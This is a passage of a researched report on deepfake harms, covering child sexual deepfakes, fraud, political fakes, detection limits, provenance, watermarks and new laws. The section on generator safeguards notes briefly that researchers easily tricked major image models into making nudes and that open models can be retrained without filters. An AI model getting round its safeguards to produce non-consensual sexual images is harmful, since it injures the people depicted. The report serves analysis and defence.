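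The European case partly concerns what X should have foreseen. Large platforms must assess the risks of their services every year, but X's three reports never mentioned Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. A separate EU ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December while the case continued.

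### Sexual images of children

The largest estimate comes from household surveys that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, carried out in 11 countries with INTERPOL and the child protection network ECPAT. It found that at least 1.2 million children had been victims of sexual deepfakes in the past year, including one child in 25 in some of the countries. Interviewers spoke to one child aged 12 to 17 and one parent or carer in each household, and the samples were meant to represent each country as a whole.

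The 1.2 million figure is a projection from the samples. It covers only those 11 countries and leaves out younger children, children who don't know a deepfake of them exists, and those who would not tell an interviewer.

In the US, the child protection non-profit Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About 6% said they had been victims of deepfake nudes, and 13% knew someone who had. The 6% is not directly comparable with UNICEF's one in 25 because Thorn included young adults and asked whether this had ever happened to them.

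Hotlines find far fewer cases. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down, publishes several counts, which are easy to confuse:

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 |
| AI videos alone | 13 | 3,440 |
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 |
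| All confirmed reports | 291,730 | 312,030 |

The growth was 14%, 154% or more than 260-fold, depending on the row of the table. The 14% figure comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the two years are comparable, it combines a fall in still images from about 7,000 to 4,589 with a rise in videos from almost none to 3,440. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) adds that 2,230 of the videos were in the most extreme category under UK law.

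Reports with AI material made up about 0.16% of all reports the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) confirmed in 2025. That share is a poor measure of how many children are affected, because the IWF mostly sees what people report or its analysts find online, and a fake that pupils share in a private chat may never reach it. Its totals also don't count individual children, since one person can make many images of the same child.

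Reports from children are closer to the school cases. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) describes 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 reports contained illegal material. Greater awareness of the reporting service could explain part of the rise.

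### What happens to the people in the images

Women and girls are the main targets. AI Forensics judged that 81% of the people in minimal attire in its Grok sample presented as women. Conger and colleagues found that victims included actresses, musicians, influencers and everyday users of X. One woman replied to a sexualised image of herself by demanding that it be deleted immediately.

The Canadian commissioner lists the risks as damage to reputation, bullying, lost work, grooming and sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or complies. These harms are reasonable to expect, but the list does not show how often each one occurs. In Thorn's survey, 84% of young people said that deepfake nudes harm the person shown.

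Research on real intimate images shared without consent is more detailed than research on deepfakes. *Revenge Porn and Mental Health* (Bates, 2017) reports post-traumatic stress, anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts in a study based on interviews with 18 women. A sample that small cannot show how common these effects are, and some may differ when the image is fake.

### Fraud and impersonation

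The FBI reported AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Those losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to its internet crime centre.

The $893 million covers complaints that "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, so it is not a total for deepfakes. The FBI's examples include fake social media profiles and identity documents as well as cloned voices. The figure also leaves out victims who never realised that a voice was fake and those who told nobody. The FBI says the total may be too low.

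Even a victim who knew all the facts would have trouble separating the deepfake's role from the rest of the fraud. Suppose someone sees a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment, exchanges messages with an "adviser" for a month and then sends $50,000 to a fake trading site. The video may have started the fraud, but the messages and the site were also necessary, and the police will probably record the whole loss as investment fraud. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the FBI's AI total, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

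Advertising figures have the same limitation. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 3 December 2026) said that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Some of the advertisements used AI-made content to impersonate public figures, but the Commission did not say how many. Meta can still contest the findings.

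In a fraud against the British engineering firm Arup, a deepfake defeated a check that seemed sensible. Hong Kong police described the case in February 2024, and Arup later confirmed that it was the victim.

1. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam.
2. The fraudsters invited the employee to a video call. The financial officer and several colleagues seemed to be there, but everyone else on the call was fake. Police believe the fraudsters had prepared the footage from public recordings.
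3. The familiar faces overcame the employee's doubts. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, worth HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) in all.
4. The employee discovered the fraud after contacting head office.

The employee was right to be suspicious, but the video call could not verify the message because the people who sent it had also arranged the call. Calling the financial officer on a number already on file would have been an independent check. Bloomberg reported that in a similar attempt in July 2024, a Ferrari executive asked a caller who sounded like the chief executive which book he had recently recommended, and the caller hung up.

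### Political deception

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the following two years, partly because of AI. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received calls that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden still won easily. The US communications regulator fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million.

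Nobody has a reliable worldwide count of political deepfakes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan studied cases that WIRED magazine had collected from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and thought people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The collection leaves out anything journalists did not notice, including fakes in private messages.

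In an experiment reported in *Political Deepfakes Are As Credible As Other Fake Media And (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger showed a large sample of Americans invented scandals about a politician. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake video believed it, but text and audio versions were about as convincing.

Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The video left more of them uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. A politician might exploit such doubt by calling a true story fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) with more than 15,000 Americans. False denials helped politicians keep support when the scandal was reported in text, but did little when it was shown on video.

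These results are good evidence that a single deepfake will not usually change many votes. They are weaker evidence about the best current fakes, because the videos were made with older tools, and about fakes that spread the night before a close election, which are hard to reproduce in an experiment.

Measuring persuasion also misses deepfakes that harm politicians without misleading voters. In December 2024, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, reported finding sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

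## Can deepfakes be detected, labelled or prevented?

Detection software is much more useful against fraud, which depends on deceiving the victim, than against fake nudes, which do harm even when people know they are fake. Even for fraud, the most dependable check does not involve examining the file. Other measures record where a file came from, stop generators from making fakes or block copies of them.

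### How detectors work, and why new generators defeat them

An automatic detector is usually a neural network that developers train on thousands of files labelled real or fake. It gives each new file a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a file counts as fake. Some video detectors score individual frames and average the results, while others examine how the picture changes between frames.

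A deepfake detector can learn any difference that separates the real files from the fakes in its training data. Many older training videos show one person's face pasted over another's, so a detector can do well on them by finding the faint edge around the face. A newer generator that produces the whole scene leaves no such edge for the detector to find.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on 271 real clips of people speaking and 2,420 fakes from seven recent video generators. All nine were trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. The main measure was the chance that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%. One detector fell from 94.3% on a set of face swaps and talking faces to 49.8% on the new videos, where the best of the nine reached only 69.7%. Another detector scored 13.6% on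 videos from Grok Imagine, so it usually rated the fakes as less suspicious than the real clips.

Newer training data helps, but unevenly. Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on videos from a single new generator, HunyuanVideo. Its score on Grok Imagine videos rose from 66.5% to 96.8%, although it had not been trained on any of them, but its score on Kling videos fell slightly. When they retrained it on videos from LTX instead, its average score fell. A company that buys a detector therefore needs regular updates, and even an updated detector may not work on videos from the next generator.

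### Results on fakes that people have shared

Changes made to a file as it is shared can also make deepfakes harder to detect. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists captions, stickers, scrolling comments and beauty filters among the additions that can interfere with detection. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) reports that even ordinary JPEG compression can make detectors much less accurate.

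*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of these conditions. It used 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them presented as evidence of news events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Reviewers confirmed each fake from evidence such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. Ten detectors that rely only on visual traces caught an average of 27.6% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real photographs accepted, was 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

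| Source | Result on older or other test sets | Result on newer or circulating fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 99% accuracy on the 2019 collection | 68.2% accuracy |
| Shykula and colleagues, best detector on the new videos | 89.9% chance of ranking a fake above a real clip | 69.7% |
| Yu and colleagues, best detector on the other test sets | 95.0% balanced accuracy, averaged over eight sets | 60.6% |

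General-purpose AI models did better in the same test, averaging 73% balanced accuracy, with Gemini 3.8 Flash highest at 79%. They can use knowledge of the world as well as visual traces. Kimi K3 correctly judged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire to be fake, partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. But some of the models' success depended on clues other than what the picture showed. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a fake news image with a visible watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted it after the researchers cropped out the watermark. Some of the images may also have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their results.

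Small edits were especially hard to catch. In one case, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems tested could distinguish the edited picture from the original. The test includes only fakes that had already been exposed, so it can't measure how well detectors perform on fakes that nobody has noticed.

Commercial detectors have done somewhat better than open-source ones, but not well enough to settle a dispute over whether something is fake. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) report that the leading commercial product was right 82% of the time on deepfakes shared during 2024, compared with 61% to 69% for three open-source detectors. They raised a simple open-source method to 81% by tuning it better, so paying more does not guarantee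 a much better detector.

### How well do people tell real from fake?

Human results range from little better than guessing to 85%, depending largely on the material.

| Study | Participants | Material | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* | 1,664 | Portraits from two generators available in July 2025 | 85.2% overall |
| Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* | 165 | Images chosen because they were difficult | 54% overall |
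| *Synthetic Realities* (2026) | 87 | Videos of history, film and nature | 60% overall; 43% for videos generated from text |
| Shykula and colleagues | About 118 | Silent five-second clips of people speaking | 52.6% of fakes; 76.0% of real clips |
| Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* | 300 | Voice recordings | 60.8% of clones; 67.4% of real voices |

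Kim and Kim's result counters claims that nobody can spot a fake any more. Their participants saw portraits from generators whose style many people had learned to recognise, and "painting-like" was among the most common reasons they gave. Among people using phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or roughly 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65.

The newest fake videos give people far fewer visible clues. Participants in Shykula and colleagues' study identified only 25.2% of the fakes that LTX had made from a real opening frame. They called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so they were about as suspicious of genuine footage as of these fakes. Several detectors did fairly well on the same videos, which suggests that they picked up traces people couldn't see.

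Training can help people spot deepfakes. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes earlier experiments in which accuracy on faces rose from 48.2% to 59% after participants studied common flaws in AI images. But the next generator's images may not have those flaws. All these participants also knew they were looking for fakes, whereas an employee on a video call is usually thinking about the work.

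### One million uploads

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose users upload one million files to a platform and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are harmful fakes. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real files will find 900 fakes and miss 100. It will also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 real files, so only about one flagged file in 12 will be fake. Google's search for hostile web pages needed several stages because of the same problem.

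Real detectors can do much worse. The table applies the rates from Yu and colleagues' test to the same million uploads:

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real files flagged | Fakes among flagged files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 900 | 9,990 | About 1 in 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 600 | About 15,700 | About 1 in 27 |
| Average of ten visual detectors | About 276 | About 115,900 | About 1 in 420 |

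Ordinary uploads may be easier to judge than the images in that test, so these figures are not forecasts. But they show why a platform shouldn't delete files based on a detector's result alone. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more fakes through. It would be more sensible to send flagged files to people who can look at the account, the caption and any complaints.

The hypothetical detector would be far more useful to a newsroom that checks only suspicious pictures. If 500 of 1,000 such pictures are fake, it catches 450 and wrongly flags five real ones, so about 99% of its warnings are correct. The newsroom would still need other evidence to identify the 50 fakes the detector missed.

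### Content Credentials

Instead of looking for signs of fakery, a camera or generator can attach a record of how it made the file. The main standard for such provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. It calls the record a Content Credential, and the process works roughly like this:

1. The camera, editing program or AI generator writes down what it did, for example that an AI model generated the image.
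2. It calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the protected content.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key. A certificate shows whose key it is.
4. Anyone with compatible software can check the signature, recalculate the hash and see whether the two still match.

A valid signature shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. C2PA (2025) itself warns that Content Credentials do not show whether content is true, and that provenance is "not always complete". A genuine photograph of a flood can have a valid credential and still appear under a caption that names the wrong town.

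The signing device can also be at fault. According to *Content Credentials*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, a flaw in a Nikon camera in 2025 let people combine an inauthentic image with a genuine photograph and get a valid signature on the result. Nikon rightly revoked the certificates, but this also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong.

Credentials often get lost. A screenshot creates a new file without the credential, and a platform can drop it when compressing an upload. imgkey's *how content credentials work*, an anonymous guide and so a weak source, reports that LinkedIn and TikTok usually keep credentials while X removes them by default. Software can recover a lost credential by matching the image's fingerprint, but only if the publisher has already stored that fingerprint and a copy of the credential in a registry.

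### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it can survive even if the attached record is lost. Google's SynthID, for example, changes an image's pixels in ways people can't see but Google's software can recognise. Google designed the watermark to survive ordinary cropping, filters and compression, though heavy editing can weaken it.

| | Content Credential | SynthID watermark |
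|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In data attached to the file | In the pixels or sound |
| Who can read it | Anyone with compatible software | People with access to a SynthID detector, such as the one in Google's Gemini app |
| Exact copy of the file | Survives | Survives |
| Screenshot or re-encoding | Often lost | Often survives |
| What it can show | Who signed the file and what edits they recorded | That a tool using SynthID made or altered it |

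Restricting access to a watermark detector makes it harder for an attacker to practise removing the watermark, but outsiders then have to trust the results the company reports. A watermark does not prove deception, because someone might have used an AI tool only to sharpen a real photograph.

The absence of a watermark is much weaker evidence than its presence. Suppose half of all fakes have a readable mark and no real files do. Among the million uploads, the platform would identify 500 of the 1,000 fakes with no false alarms. The other 500 would be mixed in with 999,000 real files that also have no mark. If a journalist thought a particular picture was equally likely to be real or fake, finding no mark would only lower the chance that it was fake to one in three. A missing mark therefore does not show whether a picture is real or fake, since many fakes and most genuine photographs lack one.

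### Safeguards inside the generator

A company that runs an image generator can stop a fake before it reaches the user. It can refuse a request for a nude image of a real person, check an uploaded photograph, or examine the finished image. Using several of these checks helps because a harmlessly worded request can still produce a sexual image.

*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Google both block requests to show someone naked, but that users can get around the blocks. It links to an October 2026 Ars Technica report in which researchers said that new models from both companies were easy to trick into making nudes. A company can fix its own service after such a finding, but users may then find another way around the blocks.

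Imperfect safeguards are still worth having. X's restrictions on Grok, for example, sharply reduced the share of revealing images on Grok's public account. Determined abusers might have switched to other tools, but many people who use a convenient tool won't look for another when it disappears.

Safeguards are much weaker in openly released models. Anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filters, or train it further to produce what the developer tried to prevent. The developer can't recall the copies. ASIS International's *Researchers* describes an Oxford Internet Institute study that found nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake tools on one platform. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since 2022, and 96% of the tools targeted identifiable women.

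Sites that host such models can still limit access to them. Many users lack the hardware or patience to run a model themselves, so they use one that somebody else has put online. AI Forensics tested nine leading image editors on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and found that seven readily turned a picture of a clothed woman into a topless one. Removing those editors would put the models behind them out of reach of many casual users, though the models would still exist.

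### Matching images that someone has already reported

Platforms can look for copies of a known harmful image without deciding whether AI made it. They use a perceptual fingerprint, which stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the image. The hash in a Content Credential, by contrast, is meant to reveal any change.

Software can make a simple fingerprint of a picture by shrinking it to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares. It writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest, which gives 64 digits. A compressed copy might differ from the original in three digits, whereas two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 if their digits were random. A platform might count two pictures as a match if their fingerprints differ in ten or fewer digits.

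If the digits were random, two unrelated pictures would match by accident about once in 100 million comparisons. Checking a million uploads against a list of a million images takes a trillion comparisons, which would produce about 10,000 accidental matches. Practical systems therefore use longer fingerprints. PDQ, which Meta released for other companies to use, produces fingerprints with 256 digits.

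Victims can use this technology without giving the image to a platform. StopNCII, a service for adults run by the British charity SWGfL, creates the fingerprint on the victim's device and shares only the fingerprint with participating companies. Take It Down, run by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, does the same for images of people under 18.

Fingerprint matching requires a copy of the image, which a victim may not have. It also can't detect a new fake made from the same original photograph, because the new picture has a different fingerprint. Sites that don't take part won't check images against the list of fingerprints, and a platform can't normally check images inside an end-to-end encrypted chat. The method is best at sparing victims from reporting the same picture repeatedly.

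### Checking the request instead of the file

Anyone who receives a payment request needs to know whether the supposed sender really made it. The Arup employee could have found out by calling the chief financial officer on a number already on file. The quality of the fake does not affect that check, because the fraudster does not control the call.

Judging the voice is much riskier. Barrington and colleagues point out that detection tools mostly work on recordings, not live calls, so the person on the phone has to decide without them. In another part of their study, listeners who weren't told to expect AI usually thought a clone and a real recording came from the same speaker. Those listeners were closer to the position of an employee who thinks the boss is calling.

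An employee who calls back to check a payment request has to use contact details from before the request, because the fraudster may answer a number given in the suspicious email. The check can also fail if someone has already changed the number in the company's records, or if the employee skips it because the caller says the payment is urgent. Requiring a second person to approve large transfers helps with the last problem. Families can do the same by hanging up on a frightening call and ringing their relative back on a number they already have.

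### Which measure suits which use?

| Situation | Most useful measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| An employee receives a payment request | A call to a number already on file | People may skip it under pressure |
| A newsroom receives a suspicious picture | A search for the original and its source, with marks and detectors as clues | It may take longer than the picture takes to spread |
| A photographer wants to prove where a picture came from | A Content Credential from the camera | Platforms may remove it |
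| A platform screens uploads | Fingerprints for known images; marks and detectors to choose files for review | New, unmarked fakes can get through |
| Someone makes or shares a fake nude | Generator safeguards beforehand; removal and fingerprint matching afterwards | Open models and private chats |

An "AI-generated" label would do very little for the classmate in the school photograph. It might help if other pupils believed the picture was real, but they could still see it. She needs the platform to remove the picture quickly and block further copies, which some laws now require. Detectors, labels and fingerprint lists can't remove copies that pupils have already saved to their phones.

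## What do the new deepfake laws do, and do they work?

Laws against fake nudes can punish the people who make or post them, ban companies from supplying the tools, require platforms to remove the images, or require labels. Several of the most important laws took effect only in 2026, so their requirements are much clearer than their effects.

| Act that the law regulates | Example | Who has to comply |
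|---|---|---|
| Posting an image | The criminal part of the US TAKE IT DOWN Act | The person who posts it |
| Making an image | The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 in England and Wales | The person who makes it or asks for it |
| Supplying the tool | The EU ban on nudification tools; Minnesota's law | Companies and developers |
| Hosting the result | The 48-hour removal rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Online platforms |
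| Failing to label | The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act | Toolmakers and organisations that publish deepfakes |

### Crimes of posting and making

More countries punish sharing sexual deepfakes than making them, though a growing number punish both. The table draws mainly on Bailie's comparison of laws on images of adults. Images of children usually come under older and stricter laws.

| Place | What is a crime | What prosecutors must prove about the offender's state of mind | Maximum prison term |
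|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Making or requesting an image | The act was intentional, without consent or a reasonable belief in it; motive is irrelevant | Magistrates' courts only, so normally six months |
| South Korea | Making an image; also possessing, buying, saving or watching one | No intention to distribute it, since a 2024 change | 7 years for making; 3 for the rest |
| Australia (federal) | Transmitting an image | Knowledge that the person did not consent, or recklessness about it | 6 years; 7 if the offender also made or altered it |
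| Canada | Sharing an image and, in some cases, threatening to | Knowledge that the person did not consent, or recklessness about it | 10 years |
| Ireland | Sharing an image or threatening to | Intent to cause harm, or recklessness about it | 7 years |
| US (federal) | Publishing an image or threatening to | The act was knowing | 2 years |
| Florida | Making or requesting an image | The act was wilful | 5 years |
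| Texas | Making or sharing an image | For threats, intent to coerce, extort, harass or intimidate | 1 year; 6 months for threats |

Denmark's government has instead prepared changes to copyright law that would give people rights over AI-made copies of their own voice and appearance. In August 2026 this was still a proposal, and Bailie describes a continuing debate about whether copyright is the right legal basis and whether Denmark needs the new rights at all.

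The rules on intent matter most when the offender has a plausible excuse. Suppose a pupil makes a fake nude of an adult teacher, shows it to friends and says it was a joke. In England and Wales, the excuse is no defence to the crime of making the image, because the prosecution doesn't have to prove a motive. In Ireland, prosecutors would have to show that the pupil meant to cause harm or was reckless about causing it, though they might well succeed.

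If the pupil never shows the picture to anyone, the federal laws of the US, Australia and Canada in the table do not apply, although some states go further. Victoria and New South Wales punish making such an image with up to three years in prison. A ban on making these images is hard to enforce while the picture stays on one phone, because nobody else knows about it. The ban becomes useful if the picture gets out and the police can prove who made it but not who posted it first.

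The maximum sentences are a poor guide to how seriously each country treats deepfakes. Canada's ten-year maximum is for a broader offence that also covers real intimate images, and it applies only when a case is tried under the more serious of two procedures. The English offence covers only making a deepfake. Actual sentences would be a better comparison, but few have been imposed under laws this new.

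EU countries have until June 2027 to meet a common minimum standard for criminalising the sharing of sexual deepfakes. Some already exceed it. In the Netherlands, for example, making or possessing a sexual image of someone without their consent carries up to one year in prison, and distributing one carries up to two years.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the main US federal law on intimate images, makes it a crime to publish them without consent and sets a removal rule for platforms. President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The law is separate from Take It Down, the fingerprint-matching service for images of children.

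After a year to prepare, platforms have had to comply with the removal rule since 19 May 2026. They must give people a way to request the removal of an intimate image shared without consent, and must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The rule covers real images as well as deepfakes. It applies to social media, messaging services and sites for sharing pictures or videos, according to guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces the rule.

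A valid request needs four things, which the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists:

- the signature of the person shown, or of someone authorised to act for them;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual;
- contact details.

Requesting removal is much easier for a victim than going to court. The victim doesn't have to prove who made the image or whether it is fake, and a parent can make the request for a child. But someone has to find each image first. The rule on copies is also limited, because a cropped or recompressed picture is no longer identical. Orrick advises platforms to use perceptual fingerprints, which can recognise altered copies, but says it is unclear how thoroughly the law requires platforms to search.

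When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or offer no way to make them. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 large companies the week before, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. Platforms can face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 could owe about $53 million.

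On 20 May, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, complaining that they seemed to have no process for removing images that appeared on their sites. The FTC did not order the companies to stop making the images, because the removal rule does not forbid that. A nudification service could therefore comply by adding a request form and answering requests within 48 hours, while continuing to undress people in photographs. US authorities would need another law to close such a service.

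### Will platforms remove too much?

Critics of the removal rule, including digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue that it encourages platforms to delete lawful material. A platform can be fined for wrongly keeping an image, but the act protects it from being sued if it wrongly removes one in good faith. Someone could exploit this by sending a false removal request about a news photograph, a work of art or a picture that an adult performer published willingly.

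Suppose a reviewer thinks there is only a 10% chance that a removal request is justified. If the FTC fined every violation at the maximum, the expected penalty would be about $5,300 for keeping the picture and nothing for removing it. A company that cared only about fines would therefore remove the picture, even though it was 90% sure the picture was lawful.

The incentive shrinks if fines are unlikely. If the FTC penalised one violation in a thousand, the expected penalty would fall to about $5, which might be less than the cost of reviewing the request properly. The platform would then have little reason to remove lawful pictures or to act quickly on justified requests.

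Orrick calls the 48-hour window short and recommends automated tools that can find and block intimate images before anyone complains. Such tools would also flag some lawful pictures, which could make mistakes more common.

Supporters of a short deadline can reply that delay does more damage than a mistaken removal, because a platform can restore a lawful picture but can't recall a fake nude that other people have saved. The signature and contact details also discourage anonymous mass complaints, though they would not stop a determined liar.

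That is a good argument for acting quickly, but not for leaving the person who posted the picture without a remedy. Orrick suggests that platforms tell both sides what they decided. If the law also required platforms to hear appeals promptly, it could keep the 48-hour limit and still get many wrong removals reversed. There seems to be no public data on how many removals have been wrong.

### How the EU came to ban the tools

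The EU's ban on nudification tools began as an addition to a bill meant to simplify its AI rules. Members of the European Parliament had already been pressing for a ban, and the images that Grok produced around the start of 2026 brought the issue far more attention, as Koever recounts. EU law had dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the bill through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers saw the bill as a chance to close that gap.

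Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026), and the final law followed on 8 July. Companies then had until 2 December to adapt. The process took about eleven months from the peak of the Grok episode. That is quick for EU legislation, partly because a suitable bill was already under way.

The AI Act ban covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or sound depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

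Consent has to be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it has to be for the creation of that material. Someone who posts a holiday photograph has not consented to having it turned into a nude image. A company can still offer a tool for making intimate images of consenting adults, but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) it should have a reliable way to collect and prove the person's consent.

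The definition of intimate parts includes genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban doesn't cover realistic, partly nude pictures that show none of these and no sexual activity, which leaves out much of what made Grok notorious. The estimate of 3 million sexualised images included swimwear, so the ban would probably still allow AI systems to produce an unknown share of them. Other laws, such as privacy laws, could still apply.

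### The exemption for safeguards

A company breaks the ban automatically if its system is meant to produce the forbidden material. General-purpose image generators get different treatment, because almost any of them could produce a nude if it had no filters. Such a system is illegal only if both of these are true:

- it can foreseeably and repeatably produce the material without significant technical changes;
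- it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people report.

The safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. They count as adequate if they meet the best current practice and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. They don't have to be perfect, and no generator could meet that standard.

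It is hard to decide which safeguards are sufficient. Researchers easily got nudes from OpenAI's and Google's models, and regulators could treat this as proof that the safeguards are inadequate or as misuse that the companies must now correct. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines cover the AI Act's older prohibitions but not the new ones, as Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, points out. The first contested cases will therefore have to establish much of the standard.

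The ban also applies to "deployers", the organisations and professionals who use an AI system, if they use it to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. National criminal law therefore governs the case of a pupil who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph, although the company that supplied the tool may be breaking the EU ban.

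### Modified open models

AlgorithmWatch warned lawmakers not to make developers of openly released models liable for every possible misuse by others, saying this would hold back open research and favour the largest companies. According to Koever, the new rules take account of this. They treat a deliberately altered open model, such as one with its safeguards removed, as a new system and hold whoever altered it responsible.

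This is a fair way to divide responsibility. The original developer still has to release the model with reasonable safeguards, and which later corrections are reasonable depends on how the developer distributed the model. But the person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous and live outside the EU. Regulators may find it easier to act against the sites that host such models than against each person who uploaded one.

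### Who enforces the EU ban?

National authorities are responsible for most AI systems. Germany's is the Federal Network Agency, which received more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act, Koever reports. Ireland's authority matters more than the country's size would suggest because Google and Meta have their European headquarters there. The Irish authority was only five months old when the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

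The largest companies can fall under the European Commission's AI Office instead. With some exceptions, the office is solely responsible for a system if the same corporate group developed both it and the general-purpose model behind it. The Commission also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms. Grok on X seems to meet both conditions, so a new case about it would probably go to the Commission.

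For a system built into a large platform, the Commission starts from the risk assessments the platform must already write under the Digital Services Act. This would not have helped much with X in the past, since its three reports never mentioned Grok. The Commission can still run its own investigation. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system it supervises, the office has four months to say whether it will.

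### Labels on AI-made content

The AI Act also has labelling rules, with different dates for old and new systems:

| Duty | Who has to comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made content so that software can recognise it | Providers of systems first released on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| The same | Providers of systems released earlier | 2 December 2026 |
| Disclose that published content is a deepfake | Organisations and professionals who use AI to make it | 2 August 2026 |

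The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the later date is a grace period for older systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for small companies.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The Commission and a board of national representatives have judged the code adequate for this purpose, according to another law firm, Reed Smith. The Commission also published guidelines on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines are not binding but are meant to influence how national authorities enforce the rules, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

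These duties could make honest use of AI easier to recognise, and marks that generators add automatically may sometimes expose a careless deceiver. The duties will do little against fraudsters, who won't disclose a fake and can choose a tool that adds no mark, and even less for people shown in fake nudes. It is far too early to say how many companies comply, since the grace period for older systems ended only this week.

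### Minnesota's law and the case against it

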